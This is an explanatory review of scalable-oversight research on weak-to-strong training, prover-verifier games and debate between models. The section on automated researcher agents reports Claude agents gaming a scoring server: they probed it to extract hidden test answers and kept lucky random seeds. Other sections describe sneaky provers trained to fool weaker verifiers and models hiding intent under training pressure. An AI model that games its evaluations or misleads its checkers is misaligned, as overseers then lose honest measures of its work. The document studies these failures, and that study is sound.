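How much of the performance gap the students recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, turned into yes-or-no questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra "confidence" term in training: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
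| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | Bootstrapping through models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred) | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings: roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more |

Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on the language benchmarks but less in chess, which is why bootstrapping in small steps helped in chess. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

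Results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train their assistants, since RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models without new methods.

The measure starts from the teacher's score, so it can also hide a drop in the student's own performance. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers performed worse after fine-tuning than before.

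### The confidence loss

Plain training pushes the student towards the teacher's label even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

loss = (1 − *α*) × CE(*f*(*x*), *f*_w(*x*)) + *α* × CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*_t(*x*))

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on example *x*, and *f*_w(*x*) is the teacher's probability. The student's own answer, *f̂*_t(*x*), is 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight *α* rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

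This is the same as training the student on a blend of the two answers, (1 − *α*) × *f*_w(*x*) + *α* × *f̂*_t(*x*). Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student gives it 80%. Training on the teacher's label alone would pull the student down towards 30%. With *α* at 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the student's 80% is rounded up to 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student stays close to 80%.

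If the student's 80% was a mistake, the extra term preserves that mistake too. This presumably explains why the method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which have less knowledge worth preserving. The method also needs an estimate of how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets and set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". Estimating this is practical when there are few possible answers, but not when the model has to write an essay.

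### Why a student can outperform its teacher

One reason a weaker model's labels can train a stronger one is that the stronger model already knows most of what it needs, as Burns and colleagues assumed. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on thousands.

The other reason is that some of the teacher's mistakes are hard for the student to learn. Suppose a teacher labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 70 right. Of its 30 mistakes, 20 follow no pattern, and the other 10 are sarcastic reviews that it took literally. A student that understands reviews well can't find a pattern in the 20 scattered mistakes, so it learns to tell positive reviews from negative ones and gets similar reviews right. But taking sarcasm literally is an easy rule to learn, so the student copies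 that mistake. On 100 new reviews of the same kind, it scores 90. If a student trained on true labels would score 100, this one has recovered 20 of the 30 missing points, or two thirds of the gap.

This student agrees with its teacher on 80 reviews, the 70 that the teacher gets right and the 10 sarcastic ones. Burns and colleagues also found that, with plain training, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is possible only if they share some mistakes. Larger students shared fewer mistakes with their teachers than smaller ones did, although a larger model has more capacity to memorise its teacher's errors.

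Too much training on weak labels makes this worse. When the capability gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that peak requires true labels, which a real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have.

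If students filter out some mistakes and copy others, the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Suppose another teacher gets 80 of the 100 reviews right, but all 20 of its mistakes are on sarcastic reviews. Its student learns all of these mistakes and scores 80, while the student of the less accurate teacher scores 90. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this for a simplified mathematical student, which inherits only the errors it can represent. Weighting several teachers by their own errors can then be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

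*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations for the filtering into three groups: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. These could all be true at once. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds conditions under which the student's error in simple two-layer networks scales as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would then reduce the student's to a hundredth. For other stopping times and other kinds of target, the same analysis gives a smaller improvement or none.

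### What pretraining contributes

If a student trained on weak labels succeeds mostly because of what it already knows, those labels should be of little use to a model that has barely begun pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a mathematical model and real language models in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

In the mathematical model, the correct label depends on a single direction in a *d*-dimensional space, which the student has to find. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the correct one, or 0.01 if *d* is 10,000. For hard enough tasks, this signal is so weak relative to the noise in individual examples that the student learns essentially nothing, even from true labels. Pretraining, which Yao and colleagues represent as finding the most prominent direction in unlabelled data, gives the student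 a better starting direction. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, training on weak labels can bring the student closer still.

They prove that after *T* training steps, the student's expected squared distance from the right direction is at most about

*r*ᵀ × *D*₀ + (1 − *r*ᵀ) × *D*∞, where *D*∞ = 7*δG*/*μ* + 2*φ*²/*μ*².

*D*₀ is the limit on the distance at the start, and *r* is slightly less than 1, so the weight shifts from *D*₀ to *D*∞ as training continues. In *D*∞, *μ* measures how strongly the true pattern pulls the student towards it, *δ* is the size of the training steps, *G* measures the noise in single examples, and *φ* measures the teacher's consistent bias. Smaller steps reduce the part of *D*∞ caused by noise but not the part caused by bias, which quadruples if the bias doubles.

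To test the idea on language models, Yao and colleagues used as students 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B that the developers had saved during pretraining. Teachers with about a billion parameters labelled which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia versions did not outperform their teacher, but later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off.

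Students also did better when a linear classifier could separate good replies from bad ones using the pretrained model's internal activations. This is not very surprising, since the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model. The experiments tested only judgements of replies, so they don't show how much pretraining a model needs before weak labels can help it with mathematics or code.

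### How far the comparison with people holds

Burns and colleagues point out two ways their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model, besides the differences between small models' mistakes and people's.

The first is that a future model may find people's mistakes very easy to copy. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they get a lot of practice at predicting what people will say, but no such practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes. In the film review example, human errors might all be like the errors on sarcastic reviews. A superhuman model trained on human labels could learn to predict what a person would say, which would fit the labels perfectly but leave the rest of its knowledge unused.

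The large models' training data may also have included the answers. Questions like those in the language benchmarks appear on the internet, often with correct answers from people. Nobody has written down answers that only a superhuman model could work out, so that knowledge may be harder to bring out with labels.

Burns and colleagues used image classification to test whether weak labels work without such help. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the test images right. The students were classifiers built on newer models that had learned from unlabelled images alone. The better student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with true ones, so it recovered 41.5% of the gap. Weak labels can therefore work even when the student's earlier knowledge came without any labels, at least for recognising objects.

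People may also be able to label only the easy cases. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles labeled with the correct moves. The models got better at chess puzzles overall, but they did no better, or slightly worse, on the hardest ones than before fine-tuning. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on harder ones, though training on questions of all difficulties generally worked better.

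### Students that do worse than their teachers

In most of these experiments, the training and test examples came from the same source. In practice, models are often used on cases unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays may be used on images from another hospital's machines. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain training on weak labels often produced a student worse than its teachers under distribution shift. A likely reason is that a teacher's mistakes are less random on unfamiliar examples. If every image from the new machine looks darker and the teacher labels dark images as diseased, the student can learn to do the same.

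RAVEN uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one while the student trains. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data, across tests with images, text and human preferences. It can help only if at least one teacher handles the new data.

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can also have good average accuracy and still be confidently wrong where the weak model is uncertain. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens using pairs of replies. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how strongly it favoured the reply people had preferred. They then calculated the share of the strong model's errors in which its score was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75.

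The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of dataset and training method. For the same dataset and weak teacher, it was always higher when the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning than when it learned by imitating the replies the teacher preferred. Osooli and colleagues call these cases "blind-spot deception", but the measure doesn't show any intent to deceive.

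The best predictor of a high share was how widely the strong model's scores varied, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a model whose scores all stay near 0.5 can never count as confidently wrong. There were also only eight combinations, all with models from the Llama family, and Osooli and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. Still, the 45.7% is a reason not to trust a strong model's confidence to settle cases that its weak supervisor finds difficult.

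One remedy is to train only on labels that are probably right. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% of examples on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a neural network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct, and reports students nearly as good as those trained on true labels. Repeating the process with successively larger students worked better than going straight from the weakest model to the strongest.

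### Learning from a weak model's reasoning

A weaker model can supply written solutions, which show how to reach an answer, instead of labels of a single word or number. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had small models write step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and trained larger models to imitate them. They report that this recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost.

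That figure is for a student with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion, tested on MATH, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows the same student's results with different training. On their own, the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 32.2% of the problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 59.0%.

| What the student learned from | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
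| No further training | 60.2 |
| 0.5-billion teacher, all solutions | 52.0 |
| 0.5-billion teacher, only solutions with a correct answer | 69.2 |
| 1.5-billion teacher, all solutions | 71.2 |
| 1.5-billion teacher, only solutions with a wrong answer | 70.2 |
| 1.5-billion teacher, only solutions with a correct answer | 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with true answers | 80.2 |

The student scored 79.0%, recovering 94% of the gap between the teacher's 59.0% and the 80.2% achieved through reinforcement learning. But Yuan and colleagues got that result by discarding every solution with a wrong answer, which required knowing the right answers. Without that filter, the student recovered 58% of the gap. The teacher had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning with true answers, so the method moves some of that training to a smaller model instead of avoiding it.

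Training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer still raised the student's score by ten points, so the student was evidently learning something other than correct mathematics. In one example, its answer grew from 307 tokens (words or parts of words) before training to 984 afterwards. The longer answer set out its steps as the teacher's did but didn't repeat the teacher's arithmetic error. The teacher, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to reason at length, was more useful than one with 32 billion that had not. The student presumably had the mathematical knowledge already and learned to work through problems carefully, which fits the view that weak supervision mostly brings out existing ability.

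Training on the smallest teacher's unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score by eight points. By Yuan and colleagues' measure, the student still recovered 41% of the gap, because the measure starts from the teacher's very low score. The measure is also unreliable when the teacher and student have similar scores. With a teacher of 14 billion parameters and a student of 32 billion, the gap was only 1.6 points, so a student that beat reinforcement learning by 1.6 points was counted as recovering 200% of it.

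*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the problem that imitating a weaker model can damage abilities the student already has. The method compares the outputs of two weak models, one of which is better at the target skill, and applies the difference to the student's own base model. The result serves as the teacher, so the student learns the weak model's improvement without imitating the weak model as a whole.

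### Claude agents that invent training methods

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had closed nearly the whole gap in one weak-to-strong experiment. The paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion parameters, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and a student with four billion, Qwen3-4B-Base. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had the least success. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap.

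They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The whole effort cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. The researchers adjusted other people's published methods, while the agents could invent their own and had far more working hours. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.7, still almost three times the human result.

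#### What the methods did

Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe work out which weak labels to trust, often by consulting the student. One of them, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, treats each label as a message from an unreliable witness. Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in cases like this one, the probability that A is better becomes

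(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73.

If the teacher is right 90% of the time, it falls to 0.31. The method estimates the teacher's reliability from clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's preference stays the same when the question is reworded. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities, then uses the trained student to re-estimate them.

A method that recovered 0.93 relies on the student even more. It first searches the student's internal activity, without using any labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the pattern means "better", and gives more weight to examples where the pattern and the label agree. After a short round of training, it makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make the student's verdicts confident and independent of the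 order of the two replies.

A much simpler method recovered 0.68. It first trains the student on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all the examples with smaller steps. This resembles the filtering that Burns and colleagues found mostly unhelpful, but it eventually uses every example.

#### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it. On programming problems, agents ran the code against tests to see whether it worked. They also learned to tell which model had written each program, which helped because some models' programs were correct more often than others.

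The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server without limit, and they used this to extract the hidden answers. An agent would change only its prediction on one test question and see whether the score went up. Agents also trained many copies of a model with different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and built on it.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that used them. But the agents could submit as many entries as they liked, so they chose even their legitimate methods using the same test that produced the 0.97. Some of that score could be luck or a good fit to this particular dataset.

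#### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

Trying the methods on other tasks is therefore a better test. The researchers tested two of the best methods, allowing changes only to their settings. The better one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. This second method relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

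Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the one that recovered 0.78, so Anthropic apparently never tested the 0.97 method at that scale.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's side of the calculation. They had asked the base model to choose between two replies by answering with a single letter, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that letting it reason first would work better, but they didn't test this. In the example above, if the student gives both replies a 50% chance, the method uses the teacher's label unchanged.

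Later work found better transfer on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train out ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents used.

These projects all had an automatic score, which most alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that, without one, agents are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody notices, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge such research. But to do that, a method would have to work where nobody can calculate how much of the gap it has recovered.

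## Can a stronger model be trained to write work that a weaker one can check?

A weak verifier's accuracy depends partly on how the stronger model presents its work. If a solution skips steps or jumps between methods, even a careful checker can miss a mistake. Developers can train the stronger model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. The main method is the prover-verifier game, in which the generator, called the prover, is trained to get its answers accepted and the verifier is trained to accept only correct ones.

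### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took the idea from interactive proofs but let two small neural networks work out their own method of proof. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. Training rewarded the verifier for the right answer and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that was right. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus if there was one, and of the most convincing patch if there wasn't. The verifier learned to look there and decide for itself.

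A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the right answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the right answer is no. High accuracy in training doesn't establish soundness, because a stronger prover might still convince the verifier of a false claim. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer, rejected none, because it had learned to accept messages that had never been misleading.

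The game's solution also depends on who commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues prove that the game has the right solution if the verifier commits first and the prover responds, because the verifier then does best with checks that work against any prover. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.

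### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI adapted the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. The task was grade-school mathematics, where an answer can take many values instead of just yes or no. One prover played two roles, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

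They trained the prover and the verifier on separate halves of the problems, in repeated rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong by comparing the final answer with the known one.
2. A small verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles.
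4. The new helpful and sneaky solutions join the training data for the next verifier.

Both models restart from their original state in each round, so only the verifier's training data changes. Each new verifier is trained on the tricks that fooled the previous one, labelled as mistakes, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the solutions the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role.

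| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an above-average score | *V*′ | −*V*′ |
| Wrong, with an above-average score | −*V*′ | *V*′ |
| Any solution with an average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions that score 3, 1 and −1. The average is 1, so the first solution earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. The others earn −1 each, even if they are correct. So a solution must be both correct and convincing to the verifier to earn a positive reward.

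Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score when the helpful prover's solution was right or the sneaky prover's was wrong, and −2 otherwise. This worked less well. The two provers wrote in such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then do well by recognising the sneaky prover's style without checking any mathematics. With the reward in the table, the styles also diverged in the first round, but by the last round the classifier did little better than chance.

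Without an adversary, a verifier is trained only on mistakes that a prover makes by accident. Once the prover is rewarded for the verifier's approval, it starts to produce convincing mistakes of a kind missing from the verifier's training data. Giving the prover an explicit sneaky role may not be the only way to collect such mistakes. In another version of the experiment, the prover had no role and simply maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Adding those solutions to the training data also made later verifiers harder to fool. People found the resulting solutions no easier to judge, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

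### How small should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues chose the size difference by trying verifiers from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size, measured by the computation used in pretraining. The main experiment used a verifier a thousandth as large, and training went much the same way with verifiers up to about a sixtieth of the prover's size.

With the smallest verifier, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with empty phrases about "useful concepts" and "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. But they tuned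 the mix of training data for only one verifier size, so the others might do better with different settings. The best size for the verifier relative to the prover presumably also depends on the task, since a model that can follow grade-school arithmetic may be unable to follow a research proof.

### Harder to fool

The sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions. This may have been because it shared parameters with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round of retraining. These tests show that the verifier became harder to fool, but they don't show that fooling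 it became impossible.

The wrong solutions that still fooled the checker became subtler. An early one added 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplied 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracted one result from the other to get 33. In a later one, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated the sneaky solutions piece by piece, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, as expected if a solution has a single flaw and is otherwise sound.

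### Could people check the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded the answers of four people who did no better than guessing.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes, for comparison, a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as on less heavily optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

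In the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Kirchner and colleagues found it surprising that training against a small model helped people at all.

Weaker evidence suggests that the sneaky prover also became better at fooling people. In the flawed pilot, people became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds. But only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill could be used to manipulate people.

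### The accuracy cost

The helpful prover kept only half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final scores of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which implies that the original model solved around 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It may be possible to get readable solutions with a smaller loss of accuracy. Stopping the correctness-only training early would also have given a less accurate prover with clearer solutions, but the researchers knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

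Part of the loss in accuracy may arise because a model works out its answer by writing, so having to write for a weak reader can interfere with solving the problem. Kim and Lee separate the two tasks by first training a solver for accuracy alone, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the answers. The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems and scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver. A prover trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game scored 22.3%.

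The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been a main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people could check the translations. The translator's output generally became shorter and better organised, but the experiment mainly shows that a solution can be rewritten without becoming less accurate.

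Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that a different reward for clarity could even raise accuracy. They cut off a seven-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point and gave the first part to a three-billion-parameter model to finish. If the smaller model reached the right answer, the larger one received a reward ten times as large as the reward for answering correctly itself. After this training, the larger model scored 77.0% on the competition problems in MATH-500 and 92.0% on grade-school problems, compared with 76.2% and 89.4% after ordinary training on correct answers.

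This avoids the loss of accuracy but also removes the adversary. The smaller model learns nothing and never has to reject a persuasive mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that it would make a better verifier.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a link between a model's accuracy and the clarity of its reasoning. They gave partial reasoning from 12 existing models to much weaker ones and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on this measure. Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the four most accurate, ranked first, so accuracy and clarity don't always conflict.

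Roytburg and colleagues found that in mathematics, the more a model's reasoning helped weaker models, the more often a weak checker was right when it flagged that model's solutions as wrong, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. On law-school logic puzzles, clearer reasoning went with fewer false alarms but didn't help the checker find more of the mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once they accounted for the length of the reasoning. A checker that doesn't know the relevant facts can't get them from a well-organised argument. The study covered only 12 models, none of them trained for clarity, so these correlations can't establish that such training would make checking easier.

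### Tests on code and science

Hammond and Adam-Day applied the prover-verifier game to programming and let the verifier question the prover, as in an interactive proof, instead of only scoring a finished solution. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether a Python program did what its description required. Half the programs contained a deliberately inserted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. With questioning, the trained verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained to judge alone. Some of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline, since a different training method made the verifier that judged alone much more accurate. The prover also argued about existing programs, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn to write code that is easier to check.

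A small verifier can resist some deception even without this training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions but was instructed to defend wrong ones. The less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defence. But Sonnet was only following instructions, whereas a prover trained against Haiku could search for its particular weaknesses, as Kirchner's sneaky prover did with its verifier.

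### The need for true answers

All of these training methods use known answers. In Kirchner's game, the answers determine which solutions the verifier is trained to treat as correct and whether each prover has done its job. If the labels came from a weak judge instead, the helpful prover could earn rewards for mistakes that the judge missed, and the verifier would learn to accept them.

A developer who already has the answers can reward correct ones directly, so the point of the game is to produce clear solutions and a robust verifier that will still work where nobody has the answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects would make this possible, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test the idea. Some judgements are also hard to justify in writing. People can easily recognise a face, for example, but struggle to explain how they know whose it is.

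### Clear solutions and actual reasoning

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish checking a solution from explaining the model's reasoning, because a solution can be easy to check without showing how the model found the answer. For a mathematics problem, a valid proof may be all the user needs. But even a clear solution written afterwards does little to show whether the model used a forbidden shortcut or has a hidden aim.

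Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used 40 tasks, many of them outside mathematics, to measure separately whether a model relied on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning was clear. To test reliance, they cut the reasoning short at different points and checked how much the model's answer changed. To test clarity, they removed the final answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, with and without the original question. If the question made no difference, they counted the reasoning as sufficient on its own.

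Rewarding a three-billion-parameter model only for correct answers made it rely less on its reasoning in 19 tasks and made that reasoning less clear in 17. On one task, rearranging grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Adding a reward for either reliance or clarity generally improved both without lowering accuracy. But reasoning can score well on clarity by pointing to the right answer, even if it leaves out necessary steps. The model that read the reasoning was also meant to be strong, so the result doesn't show that a weaker one could check it.

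Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on a model's reasoning, such as a reward for clarity, could make the model more likely to hide its intent. They suggest leaving the reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof, an arrangement Kim and Lee later tested. A verifier could then check the proof while a monitor reads the original reasoning, though the monitor would have to work with text that the model wasn't trained to make clear.

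## Does an opposing critic help a weaker judge?

A weaker model judging a solution has to find any mistakes by itself, even when the solution is clearly written. In debate, a second capable model argues against the first and can point out those mistakes to the judge. The theorems about debate assume perfect debaters, so only experiments can show whether real ones improve a weaker judge's verdicts.

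Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF or RLAIF, where any explanation the rater sees comes from the model that wrote the answer.

Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, the judge would be right only half the time, so this baseline is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for the answer it believes. If the consultant is right 84% of the time and the judge always agrees, the judge is also right 84% of the time, even though it catches none of the consultant's mistakes.

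Another comparison is with the judge answering alone. If debate doesn't improve on that, the stronger models have added nothing to the judge's accuracy.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-option questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters had the full text, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

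| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If a debater quotes a misleading passage, its opponent can quote the passage that corrects it, but a consultant has no opponent.

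The judges were weaker only because they had not read the story. An AI judge that could read it scored 92.5%, so the debate gave the judges much of the missing evidence but not all of it. This result is little evidence of whether debate helps a judge that has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, answered better with debate than unaided. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate.

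When nothing was hidden from the judge, the benefit mostly disappeared. On these text questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

The 2024 study also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. When that model argued alone, in what is called open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge caught many more wrong answers but accepted fewer right ones. That tradeoff could be worthwhile in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

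Asking the judges to reason step by step made them less accurate or had no clear effect. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the weaker judges' own reasoning led them to ignore better reasoning from the debaters.

### When the critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at how judges use a critique when nothing is hidden. A stronger model wrote a solution, and another copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, so neither copy had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. In the baseline, open consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

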